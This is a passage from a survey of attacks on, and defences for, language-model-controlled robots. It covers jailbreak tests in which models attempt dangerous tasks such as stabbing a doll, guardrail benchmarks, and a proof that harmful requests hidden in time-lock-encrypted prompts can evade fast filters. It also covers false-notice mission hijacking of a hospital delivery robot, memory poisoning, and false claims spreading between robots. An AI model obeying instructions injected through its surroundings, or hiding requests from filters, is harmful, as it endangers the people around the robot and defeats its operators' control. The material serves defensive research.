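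Another recent test had a very different result, even though its requests were not disguised. In September 2026 the testing company Robocurve asked AI models to perform five dangerous tasks with two robot arms, including stabbing a baby doll, putting a screwdriver into a toaster and pouring two containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* gives the results for two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable refused the doll task all 20 times but none of the other 80 requests. Astra refused only two of its 100 requests on safety grounds, neither involving the doll.

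The two tests used different models and tasks, so they do not contradict each other. ASIMOV-Jailbreak measures resistance to disguised requests, while most of Robocurve's tasks require the model to recognise a danger that the request never mentions. The doll instruction was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so either feature could explain Fable's refusals. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* adds that Robocurve tried only one wording per task and ran each model 20 times on each task. The results are strong evidence about these five scenes but weaker about others.

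Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash similarly refused to stab the doll but put a can on a lit burner and a tool into a toaster, according to Mehr News Agency's *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد*, which cites the Telegraph. The article also reports that Robocurve got robots to attempt dangerous tasks in 27% of trials, and in 88% when it blurred the camera images. If that difference holds up, alignment depends on perception as much as on training, because a model can't refuse to harm something it doesn't recognise.

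Lack of skill currently prevents some of the harm. Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, and Fable completed 34 of 80. A more dexterous robot with the same alignment would do more damage. Refusals are also an imperfect measure of safety, because some commercial robots, discussed below, refuse in words and act anyway. Google DeepMind does not present alignment as sufficient, and its terms for Gemini Robotics ER 2 forbid safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transport.

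### Checking the plan with RoboGuard

A plan check needs rules that fit the robot's surroundings, but designers cannot write a separate rule for every room in advance. RoboGuard, by Ravichandran and colleagues, uses a second language model to write the specific rules and an ordinary program to enforce them. The designer supplies a few general rules and a description of the robot's skills. In the experiments, the three general rules were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

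While the robot works, its software maintains a map of regions, objects and the connections between them. The second language model receives this map and the designer's rules, but never the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request cannot directly influence it. The model reasons through each rule and writes a restriction in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, with terms such as "always", "never" or "not until".

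A small example shows how this works. Suppose a building has a hallway, a laboratory and a storeroom, all connected to one another, and the map records a chemical spill in the laboratory. If the robot's only skill is driving to a region, its possible actions are:

{goto(hallway), goto(laboratory), goto(storeroom)}

From the general rule about hazardous areas and the record of the spill, the second language model writes:

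φ = G ¬goto(laboratory)

G means "at every step", so the robot must never drive to the laboratory. If there were several rules, RoboGuard would join their formulas with "and".

Now a user asks the robot to inspect the storeroom, and the planner proposes this route:

goto(hallway) → goto(laboratory) → goto(storeroom)

RoboGuard converts the formula into an automaton, a simple program that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Here it has two, "safe" and "violated". It starts in "safe", and if it reads goto(laboratory), it changes to "violated" and stays there. The states after this plan's three steps are safe, violated and violated, so RoboGuard rejects the plan because it ends in "violated". The route goto(hallway) → goto(storeroom) would pass. The original route would also pass if the spill weren't on the map.

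RoboGuard returns a plan unchanged if it passes. Otherwise, it returns the safety formula, and the robot has to follow a plan that satisfies that formula. Ravichandran and colleagues say the aim is to keep as much of the original plan as safety allows. They prove that the output always satisfies the formula, whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not cover the formula, which a language model generates and which can be wrong.

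The researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, with ten wordings of each in three types of environment. RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the template attack from 82.3% to 0.9% and of RoboPAIR from 92.3% to 2.3%. When RoboPAIR could adapt its attacks to RoboGuard and had access to the map and the safety formulas, 5.2% succeeded. In tests on a wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 100% to 0%. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks in each setting.

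Because the enforcement step is provably correct, all remaining failures come from missing or wrong formulas. In some tests, for example, the second language model needed to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Removing this model's reasoning step raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of environments.

Errors in the map can also cause failures. In one test on the wheeled robot, an attacker ordered it to find and hit a person. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. It blocked the approach once a person appeared on the map. If the mapping software had missed the person, RoboGuard would have approved the collision. Shared rules can make several checks fail together, just as a shared map or camera can. In *LEASH* (2026), the planner and three separate checks share one safety policy, so all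 four miss any hazard the policy omits.

### Six guardrails compared

RoboGuard and Pinpoint were tested against different attacks on different robots, so their published results do not show which location is better. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It tests six guardrails, which are safeguards outside the planner, on the same simulated household robot. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained classifiers that can check either the request or the plan. In MADRA, several language models debate whether a request is safe. RoboGuard checks plans, while AgentSpec and RoboSafe check each action just before the robot carries it out.

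The researchers used 300 harmful tasks, involving risks such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and 300 safe ones. They disguised the harmful tasks with five attacks. Three were templates from the BadRobot project. The other two, POEX and RoboPAIR, automatically search for wordings that work. For each guardrail, the researchers measured how often it intervened against an attack, how often the harmful outcome still occurred in the simulator, how often the guardrail blocked a safe request, how many safe tasks the robot completed and how much time the guardrail added.

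The table shows results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner and text-only versions of the classifiers. The times come from safe tasks with GPT-4o as the planner and include only the guardrail's own processing.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks with an intervention | Harmful outcomes | Safe requests blocked | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | Request | 60% | 18% | 3% | Under 1 s |
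| EMBGuard | Request | 68% | 17% | 18% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | Request | 52% | 25% | 6% | 9.7 s |
| Llama Guard | Plan | 52% | 20% | 18% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 60% | 18% | 27% | Under 1 s |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 7% | 24% | 3% | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 20% | 32% | 4% | About 0 s |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 77% | 15% | 75% | 22.8 s |

Every guardrail reduced harmful outcomes, but none came close to eliminating them without making the robot much less useful. RoboSafe allowed the fewest harmful outcomes, but it intervened almost as often on safe requests as on attacks. Blocking three quarters of all requests at random would reduce harmful outcomes from 42% to about 10%, below RoboSafe's 15%. With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe allowed 6% of harmful outcomes, but it blocked 91% of safe requests, and the robot completed 11% of safe tasks instead of 65%.

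The clearest evidence about location comes from Llama Guard and EMBGuard, because the researchers tested both guards before and after the planner. Checking the plan instead of the request barely changed the rate of harmful outcomes and produced more false alarms. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the false alarms increased because detailed plans contain action words that look risky out of context. A plan for making a sandwich may include picking up a knife and slicing.

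Although the averages don't show it, both classifiers did better in the worst case when they checked the plan instead of the request. With GPT-4o as the planner, Llama Guard missed between 15% and 67% of attacks when it checked the request, depending on the type of attack, but between 41% and 48% when it checked the plan. EMBGuard's range similarly narrowed from 8–65% to 35–43%. A likely reason is that an attacker can reword a request freely, whereas the plan has to contain the steps that cause the harm. For a robot whose users may be hostile, the worst case matters more than the average because an attacker can choose how to disguise the request.

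RoboGuard's results are harder to interpret. It intervened in only 7% of attacks, yet harmful outcomes fell by 18 percentage points, more than those interventions alone could prevent. The researchers attribute the gap to replanning, in which the planner replaces a rejected plan with a safer one. That would explain the gap if they counted an attack as missed whenever a revised plan eventually passed, but they count an attack as missed only if the guardrail never intervened.

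RoboGuard also let through far more harm than in its own tests, where the RoboPAIR attack succeeded only 2.3% of the time. One plausible reason is that Ravichandran and colleagues designed it around a robot that drives through buildings and inspects them. Its three general rules suit risks involving people, private spaces and hazardous areas better than risks such as an object left on a hot stove. A plan check can enforce only the rules it has, so a robot with new skills needs new rules.

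Adding camera images to the classifiers made their defence worse. When Llama Guard checked plans from GPT-4o, the share of attacks it missed rose from 44% to 66%, although false alarms fell from 22% to 12%. A picture of an ordinary kitchen may make any request look more innocent. Safeguards on robots need information about the scene, but a classifier may not use it well. RoboGuard uses the scene to set specific restrictions, so people can at least see how the information affects the decision.

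Location also affects how quickly a guardrail can stop an attack. When Llama Guard blocked a request, the task ended in 2–6% of the time it would have taken without a guardrail. Blocking the plan took 30–88% of that time, because the planner had to finish first. When AgentSpec or RoboSafe stopped an action, the robot had already carried out part of the plan. Early filters can thus save time even if they miss many attacks, as long as a later check catches the rest. The benchmark did not test such combinations.

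When the guardrails were ranked by the average of five scores, Llama Guard applied to the request came first with both planners. That ranking gives each score the same weight, and a hospital would probably weight them differently from a toy maker. The attacks targeted the planner, not the guardrails, so an attacker who could practise against a particular guardrail might get better results. The unguarded robot completed only about two thirds of its safe tasks, so some of the harmful tasks must also have failed because the robot lacked the skill. A better planner would make the same gaps in a guardrail more dangerous.

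### A theoretical limit on filters

Better training data might reduce these error rates, but it cannot make every filter reliable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some language models have harmful prompts that no sufficiently weak filter can recognise. The proof has four main premises:

- The language model produces harmful output in response to some prompts.
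- There is a large variety of harmless prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings, although its builders can try out prompts on the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take a set amount of computing time to solve, even for someone with many computers.

The third premise reflects how engineers use filters. A filter as powerful as the model would take about as much compute to run, and someone would also have to align it.

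In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key. The encrypted request looks like the random numbers that text-generating programs use to choose among likely words, so the attacker can substitute it for those numbers and produce an ordinary-looking prompt. The model can recover the encrypted request from the prompt, solve the puzzle and read the request. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

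The puzzle relies on a calculation that is slow for everyone except the person who set it:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

Here p and q are secret prime numbers, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The only known method without p and q is to start with r and square it t times, taking the remainder each time. For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77 and the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut, first dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculating 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the attacker can set the puzzle quickly, but the model needs a long time to solve it and the filter can't solve it.

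The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that any current planner is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, because it must contain a procedure for decoding hidden requests. They respond that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency Ethereum that stole more than $60 million. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a fast external filter will catch every harmful prompt, but it does not show how many a particular filter will miss. The failures in the guardrail benchmark can be explained without cryptography. The theorem also does not directly apply to Pinpoint, which uses the model's internal computation.

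A second theorem describes a model whose harmful outputs a filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The theorem depends on the assumption that neither the model nor the filter can directly check whether an output is harmful. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise.

For robots, this leaves room for checks on actions. A program can easily determine whether a route enters a forbidden region or a movement exceeds a speed limit, if its map and measurements are correct. RoboGuard's automaton checks this in one pass through the plan, and no hidden message in the user's request changes which regions the route enters. It is much harder to determine whether someone will use the hammer as a weapon, or whether the person at the door is entitled to the parcel. Ball and colleagues argue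 that in some situations the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out. They conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe and that judgement has to be part of the model. That conclusion is persuasive for harms that depend on intentions or distant consequences, but too broad for physical limits that a separate program can check.

### Harm spread over several steps

A sequence of steps can also be harmful even when each step looks harmless, so it matters which safeguard has access to the whole sequence. An input filter checks the request before the planner has turned it into steps. If the user splits a task across several requests, a filter that classifies each request separately has even less information.

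The planner has the most information, since it may have access to the conversation, its memory of earlier tasks, the scene and the new plan. Alignment could help here, and Mehr News Agency reports that Google DeepMind trained its robots to resist small, seemingly harmless commands that might gradually lead to danger. But this again relies on the planner to check itself.

A plan check can examine every step of a plan before the robot moves, and temporal logic can express restrictions on combinations of steps. For two actions a and b that are each acceptable alone, the formula G(a → G ¬b) means that once the robot has done a, it must never do b. A check on individual actions could enforce the same restriction by recording earlier actions, but it would detect the problem only after the robot had done a.

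RoboGuard's automaton returns to its starting state for each new plan, so it would miss a harmful sequence of actions split between two plans unless the map recorded the effects of the first. A designer could close this gap by keeping a log of completed actions and checking it together with each new plan. The check would then depend on the log, so neither the planner nor anyone who can falsify the robot's status reports could be allowed to alter it.

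## A delivery robot that obeys a false notice

Filters such as Pinpoint and plan checks such as RoboGuard look for harm in a request or a plan. An attacker can also change the robot's job without making its behaviour harmful. *AuthGuard-R* (Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava, September 2026) illustrates this with a hospital delivery robot. An operator asks the robot to take a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors. It may not enter private offices, record video, swap the package or deliver it to another station.

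On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and all packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be malicious, out of date or genuine. The language model that plans the robot's route treats the notice as a change to the task, so the robot drives carefully to Station 103 with the medicine.

### A safe route to the wrong place

A harmful-text filter would probably pass the notice, and correctly, because nothing in the text is harmful. Hospitals are full of genuine notices like it. Liu and colleagues make the same point that text in a robot's surroundings can be benign and still should not override the user's goal. A filter on the operator's request would not receive the notice at all, as in the ground robot's malicious image chain.

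A collision check would find nothing wrong either, because the robot drives safely. RoboGuard would intervene only if its rules or its map marked Station 103 as private or hazardous.

Chepuri and Srivastava call this kind of attack "safety-compliant mission hijacking" and define it with three yes-or-no values:

SCMH = X × SA × (1 − AA)

X is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, SA is 1 if the safety check accepts every action in it, and AA is 1 if the operator's mission authorises every action. For the delivery to Station 103, X × SA × (1 − AA) = 1 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so the attack succeeds. If the route led through a wall or a crowd, X or SA would be 0 and an ordinary check would stop the robot.

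Besides changing the destination, a false notice might make the robot carry a different package, detour through an area outside its mission, switch on a camera it doesn't need, or exceed a limit set for this job while staying within the general safety limits. In a hospital, delivering the wrong package could do more damage than going to the wrong station.

### How a description becomes a command

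A related failure in computer security is called the confused deputy problem. A program has a permission that a user lacks, and the user gets the program to misuse it. Suppose a printing service is allowed to read every file on a shared computer. A user who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it. The operating system releases the file because the service has permission to read it, without checking whether the user does.

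The delivery robot is a deputy in this sense. It has the medicine and can reach Station 103, while the person who put up the notice may have no right to direct medicine anywhere. A door that checks the robot's identity would let it through, because that identity is genuine. The same problem motivates the attacks in Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*. There, a robot may refuse an unsafe request from a stranger but accept it from another robot.

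Language models are prone to this failure because they cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions, as *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) explains. The hospital notice contains both data (Station 101 is closed) and an instruction (take packages to Station 103). A defence that removed instructions from the camera's text would delete only the second part. The planner might still decide from the first part that the medicine should go to the nearest open station.

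The robot also can't ignore everything it reads, because a "Do Not Enter" sign should sometimes override the user's instruction. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls this difficulty "trust boundary confusion": a visible sign may be either a legitimate safety constraint or an attack. The robot therefore needs a rule about what a sign may change, as well as an understanding of what the sign means.

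### A signed mission and labelled sources

AuthGuard-R enforces such a rule between the planner and the robot's controller. The planner may propose any action, but permission to carry it out comes from a mission that an authorised person has signed. The process has six steps:

1. The operator makes a request in ordinary language.
2. A program called the mission compiler turns the request into a structured record. It lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, any numerical limits and conditions, and an expiry time.
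3. The operator checks the record and signs it cryptographically, so that any later change makes the signature invalid.
4. The planner receives the task and the robot's observations, and proposes an action.
5. Another program converts the proposal into a standard format and keeps a label showing where each value came from.
6. An authorisation gate compares the proposal with the signed mission, and a separate safety gate checks whether it is physically safe.

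A language model may help fill in the record in step 2, but the record takes effect only after it passes a fixed format check and the operator confirms it. If someone asks for a package to go to "the office", the operator has to specify which package and which office before signing. In step 5, if the planner names an unknown object, the program must reject the proposal or ask for clarification, and must not substitute the nearest object.

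Both gates have to accept an action a before the robot moves:

Exec(a) = G_A(a) ∧ G_S(a)

G_A is the decision on authorisation and G_S is the decision on safety. Keeping them separate means the safety gate doesn't need data on where the medicine belongs, and the authorisation gate doesn't need to calculate stopping distances.

The labels in step 5 record provenance, meaning where a piece of information entered the system. They do not indicate whether the information is true. AuthGuard-R labels individual values because a single prompt may contain a signed task, text from a sign and the model's own explanation. One trust score for the whole prompt would mix them up. The policy then sets out what each source may do:

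| Source | Permitted effect |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Creates or updates ordinary mission fields |
| Authorised supervisor | Approves exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted state estimator | Updates verified facts, such as the robot's position |
| Text read by the camera | Describes the surroundings |
| Speech near the robot | Counts as an untrusted observation |
| Retrieved document | Provides information, unless someone has authenticated it separately |
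| Language model | Proposes actions |

Only people in the first two rows can give the robot new authority. High-risk actions may need approval from more than one of them. Entering a restricted area, for example, might require both an operator and a supervisor.

### The hospital delivery, field by field

When the planner proposes going to Station 103, the authorisation gate compares the proposal with the mission:

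| Field | Signed mission | Proposal after the notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | This delivery robot | This delivery robot | Accept |
| Object | Medicine package P₁ | Medicine package P₁ | Accept |
| Starting point | Pharmacy Desk A | Pharmacy Desk A | Accept |
| Destination | Station 101 (from the operator) | Station 103 (from the camera) | Reject |
| Route | Public corridor | Public corridor | Accept |
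| Sensors | Obstacle sensors | Obstacle sensors | Accept |
| Time | Before 14:30 | Before 14:30 | Accept |

The gate rejects the action if it finds a single mismatch, even though the safety gate would accept the action. The mismatch check works without determining whether the notice is malicious, and a more convincing notice would not help the attacker, even if the language model treated it as entirely true.

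The source label isn't strictly necessary here, because Station 103 differs from the signed destination regardless of which source supplied it. Labels matter more for conditions that change during a mission. Suppose the robot may return to base early if its battery is low. The battery level can't be fixed in advance, so the gate has to accept updates, but only from the battery sensor. Otherwise, an attacker could end the delivery with a false low-battery message.

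If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new version of the mission with Station 103 as the destination. The new version replaces the old one, and the gate then accepts the journey it previously rejected. Until then, the robot can stop or ask for instructions. But if the operator doesn't answer before 14:30, a nurse will be left without the medicine. A false notice could therefore still delay a delivery, even if it couldn't redirect it.

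The mission also leaves the planner some freedom. If the operator has approved two corridors, the robot can legitimately respond to a wet-floor notice in one by taking the other. An attacker could use a false notice to send the robot on the longer approved route, but not to a new destination.

Unlike the ground robot, AuthGuard-R also keeps a log that reveals tampering. Each entry includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) that depends on the previous entry, so changing an old entry changes all the later hashes. Because an attacker could still replace the entire log, the system regularly signs the latest hash or stores it with a separate trusted service.

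### The trials

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorised actions by hand, with changes such as a wrong destination, a wrong object or a reused mission. A safety gate alone accepted all 11, while the two gates together rejected them all. The safety gate's result doesn't show how often real safety checks miss such attacks, because the researchers designed the actions to pass that gate.

They then tested two language models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much smaller open model Qwen2.5 7B. Each trial combined a signed mission with a false instruction from an untrusted source, such as text read by a camera or transcribed speech. In half the trials, the false instruction used fixed wordings that became more insistent over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the model rewrote the attack after seeing the planner's response.

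| Planner | Attack | Trials | Deviations followed | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed wording | 60 | 11 (18%) | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 60 | 12 (20%) | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed wording | 60 | 50 (83%) | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 60 | 36 (60%) | 36 |
| Total | | 240 | 109 (45%) | 109 |

In attacks like the one in the hospital example, which try to change the robot's goal, Claude accepted the new goal in one of 20 trials and Qwen in 16 of 20. But attacks got Claude to handle the wrong object in 17 of 20 trials. Neither model switched on a tool or sensor outside its mission. A hospital that relied on the planner's judgement would therefore get very different protection depending on the model and the attack, and might have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model.

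The gate's perfect score is not very surprising, because the researchers counted a deviation only if the proposed action changed a protected field of the mission, and the gate rejects actions that don't match those fields. The trials therefore mainly show that the program works as designed. They show less about whether a real robot would give the gate accurate fields and labels, since the test software assigned the labels itself.

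There is even less evidence on legitimate actions. The gate refused none of them, but the test included only seven. If the true refusal rate were 30%, all seven would pass about 8% of the time. AuthGuard-R may well block fewer legitimate actions than the guardrails in the six-guardrail benchmark, because it compares values instead of inferring intentions, but only a larger test could establish that.

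### Where the gate can fail

The whole evaluation used symbolic actions, with no physical robot, simulator or ROS 2 control loop, so "Station 101" was only a name. A real robot has to work out which door the name refers to and whether it has arrived. If its location software places it at Station 101 when it is actually at Station 103, the gate will approve a delivery to the wrong place. The gate will also approve delivery of the wrong package if the robot misidentifies it as P₁. Altered images could cause either mistake without changing the signed mission.

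A mission can also be too broad. If the operator signs a mission to deliver to "any nurse station on this floor", the false notice works again, because Station 103 is an authorised destination. Narrower missions prevent this but need more updates when circumstances change. Operators who have to approve many updates may stop reading them carefully, and the gate accepts their signatures either way.

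In an early run, the gate accepted an attacker's false reason for the robot to return to base. The robot was meant to return only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the researchers had left that condition out of the mission. After they added it, the gate rejected the same action. Neither the signature nor the formal proofs could have revealed the omission, because both concern the mission as written.

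AuthGuard-R comes closer to Anderson's reference monitor than a language model does. Its core is about 1,800 lines of Python, which someone could realistically inspect. But its guarantees also depend on the mission compiler, the location software, the clock, the stored keys and the low-level controller, some of which may be far larger than the gate. An attacker who can send commands directly to the controller bypasses the gate.

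If the gate fails, the robot must not fall back on the planner's unchecked commands. AuthGuard-R therefore rejects ordinary actions when its registry or policy checker has an error. A separate policy authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, or returning to a marked safe position. Without these exceptions, a security failure could block the actions needed to make the robot safe.

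### Other defences against text in the scene

Most other defences act before the planner uses the text. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on robots that sort objects using a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text. Their benchmark combines 20 attack texts with three scene layouts and three wordings of the user's command. The attack texts include false signs, redefined tasks and messages presented as coming from someone in authority.

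Hardening the model's prompt was 75–100% effective, depending on the model, and two-stage verification was 85–100% effective. Masking all text in the image before the model received it was 100% effective. Masking suits a robot that can sort by colour or shape, but a delivery robot may need to read room numbers and medicine labels, and masking would also make it miss warning signs. Prompt hardening keeps the text available but still relies on the model to treat it correctly.

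Liu and colleagues list several other approaches. J-DAPT (2025) trains a detector to recognise jailbreaks that use both text and images. The firewall in RIPA (2026) combines fixed rules with a check on meaning, and covers speech and sensor data as well as visible text. A polite notice about a closed station would be hard to catch with any detector that looks for suspicious content. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* proposes a defence that addresses the underlying problem more directly. The defence separates perception from decision-making and uses several agents to judge whether a visual instruction should be trusted. That could let a robot obey a genuine safety sign without an operator's signature, although the agents' judgement may be wrong.

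These defences and AuthGuard-R address different problems. The signed mission prevents a sign from adding to what the robot may do, but a sign can still cause the planner to do less. An attacker could put up false warnings that repeatedly stop the robot. Detecting them requires judging whether a warning is true, which the authorisation gate doesn't do.

Test results for any of these defences also depend on how the text reaches the model. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies printed notices in multi-robot systems but adds the text directly to the robots' observations rather than through a camera. Its attack success rates are therefore an upper bound, since a robot using a real camera may misread or miss a notice.

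### Documents and memories

The robot could also find a false statement about Station 101 in a document it looks up, such as an old staff directory. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* counts retrieved documents, maps, memories and tool results as part of what a robot knows about the world. Liu and colleagues propose treating these sources much like signs, so that they can supply knowledge but not directly trigger a movement.

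A robot with memory can act on a false notice after the notice is gone. Suppose the robot records in memory that Station 101 is closed. Someone removes the notice that evening, but the next morning the planner retrieves the record and sends another package to Station 103. A filter on the camera would not catch the error, because the text is no longer there. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this reuse of a stored result after the original input is gone. Automatic summaries can make the problem worse by rewriting an attacker's words as the robot's own experience.

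Experiments with software agents suggest that such attacks often succeed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory attack on two agents and found an average success rate of 50.46%. The agents retrieved stored entries without checking where they came from, and existing defences against prompt injection did not solve the problem. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), an attack called MINJA succeeded 76.8% of the time using only ordinary queries to the agent, without direct access to its memory. These rates may not hold for robots, but *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a robot with a poisoned memory could repeat an unsafe physical action many times.

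One defence is to limit the trust in a memory according to its origin. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that attackers can exploit systems that judge trust from content alone, because a confident false statement scores highly. It instead uses the lower of two scores:

trust = min(provenance, content)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that text from a sign has a provenance score of 0.2, and that the note about Station 101 is clear and plausible, with a content score of 0.9. The note's trust is then 0.2, however well it is worded. If the language model summarises the note, the summary must inherit the 0.2. Passing the original label along like this is called taint tracking. If the summary instead received a new score of 0.8 because the robot's own model wrote it, the attacker's claim would gain trust just by passing through the model.

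AuthGuard-R would reject a destination from memory just as it rejects one from a sign. But a false memory could also cause harm before the operator signs. If the mission compiler uses a language model that consults the robot's memory, the compiler itself may propose Station 103. The operator would then see a neat form with the wrong station and might sign it.

### Claims from other robots

When robots work in a team, one robot's mistake can spread to the others. The first delivery robot might read the notice and report to the rest that Station 101 is closed. A digital signature would show that the report came from a genuine robot, but not that the station is closed.

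Huang and colleagues tested how such claims spread in simulated teams of robots controlled by three language models. In their external attack, the attacker could only talk to one robot. In a warehouse patrol with six robots, this caused an average of 5.6 out of six possible patrol-zone violations when the robots used Qwen3, and 1.6 when they used GPT-4o. The robots' prompts included safety rules. In a second attack, the attacker controlled one of the robots and could send messages in its name.

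When the robots sent messages directly to one another, an outsider's claim became part of their coordination in 92.9% of cases. When a central planner collected their reports and assigned the work, the figure was 30.4%. These two groups performed different tasks, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. In a third arrangement, robots performed the same tasks as the central planner group but talked among themselves after receiving an initial central plan, and the figure was 45.5%. This suggests that routing reports through a central planner helps, but by less than the first comparison implies.

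The researchers built the Claim Provenance and Verification (CPV) Gate to check claims before other robots rely on them. It looks for evidence, such as a local inspection or a verified record, and classifies each message as verified, unverified, contradictory or in need of a local check. Verified messages pass unchanged, and the others pass with a warning that the claim doesn't prove, for example, that a task was completed or approval was given.

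Across six combinations of attack and communication method, the CPV Gate reduced the average violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%. It worked best against outsiders. In one task, the violation rate fell from 87.5% to 37.5% when the attacker was an outsider, but only from 66.7% to 54.2% when the attacker was a compromised robot. The tests all used Qwen3 in simulation, with three runs of each combination. They measured only attacks, so they don't show how much the warnings would disrupt honest teamwork.

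The remaining violations are unsurprising, because the language model still makes the final decision after reading the CPV Gate's warning. AuthGuard-R is stricter, but it protects a different kind of information. It can stop another robot's message from changing a signed destination, but it cannot establish whether a corridor is clear or a package has already arrived. False claims about either could disrupt a delivery without changing the mission. AuthGuard-R's list of sources also doesn't include other robots, so a hospital with a fleet would have to add a rule for them.

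Some claims are worth sending a robot to check. *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (Bin Khalid and Min, 2026) proposes a method called Verify-Adapt-Hold. A few robots inspect the place in question, a limited number provisionally change their plans if necessary, and the rest keep their trusted plans. In tests with false reports of obstacles, this limited disruption across the team. In the hospital, one robot could drive past Station 101 to check it while the others continued their deliveries. If the station were closed, an operator would still have to approve a new destination for the medicine.

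## Commercial robots whose action module misreads the language model

The hospital robot's planner chose the wrong destination, so a check on its proposal could catch the mistake. A robot can also move wrongly when its language model is right, because another component turns the model's words into motion. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this step in four commercial robots: the humanoids Unitree G1, AgiBot X2 and Booster K1, and the four-legged Unitree Go2.

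In these robots, a large language model interprets the user's words and writes a reply. A smaller action module then matches the reply to stored movements, which the robot performs. Huang and colleagues call this module a small model, but their reverse engineering showed that it can rely on simple text matching, such as searching the reply for the names of known actions.

### Three intents

The study compares three intents: I_U, which the user expresses, I_L, which the large model derives from the user's words, and I_S, which the small model derives from the large model's reply. In normal operation they agree:

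I_U = I_L = I_S

If the action module misreads a correct reply, only the last one differs:

I_U = I_L ≠ I_S

The large model can also depart from the user's intent, and the action module then carries out the large model's version:

I_U ≠ I_L ≈ I_S

The large model may misinterpret a remark, as when a G1 treated criticism of an explanation as a request to walk. It may also interpret the remark correctly but add an action that nobody requested, as when an AgiBot X2, asked to imagine a hug, answered the question and then performed one.

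### A coding request that ended in a punch

A user asked a G1 for some short Python code and explained that a function in it only printed text. The function had the same name as a punch in the robot's firmware. The language model correctly treated this as a programming task and returned the code. The action module found the name in the reply, and the robot threw a straight punch. I_U and I_L were both "write code", while I_S was "punch".

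The fault arose at the interface between the large model and the action module, where text for the user and commands for the motors arrived in the same reply. An input filter had no reason to block the request, because asking for code is harmless. Alignment didn't fail either, because the large model interpreted the request correctly and chose no movement. A check on the large model's plan would have found nothing to reject. To stop the punch, a check would have to examine the movement that the action module selected.

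Other safety rules on these robots are also in the wrong place to catch this fault. The Go2 asks for confirmation before it jumps forward, but only if the large model recognises that someone has requested a jump. If the action module introduces the jump, the robot can perform it without confirmation. The Booster K1 is designed to accept one action per interaction, but some inputs trigger several. Placing the confirmation step and the one-action limit after the action module would apply them to every movement it selects.

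### Searching for unrequested movements

Huang and colleagues built TARS to find such cases. It uses fuzzing, which tests software with many varied inputs and looks for unexpected behaviour. TARS simulates an attacker who can only talk or type to the robot and never openly orders an action. It ran more than 133,000 tests, identifying movements from video and, where possible, the robot's logs, and discounting default gestures. It then replayed promising inputs in new sessions to see whether the movement recurred.

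Motion capture could detect only 831 of the 1,783 actions that commands triggered on the G1. Most of the others were commands that the robot received but could not carry out in its current position, such as walking while seated. Someone watching the robot without checking the logs would have missed these faults, even though the same command might move the robot once it stood up.

The table groups the distinct failures by type. For the middle column, the researchers replaced the large model on the G1 and Go2 with Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 and rebuilt the connection to the robots' own controllers.

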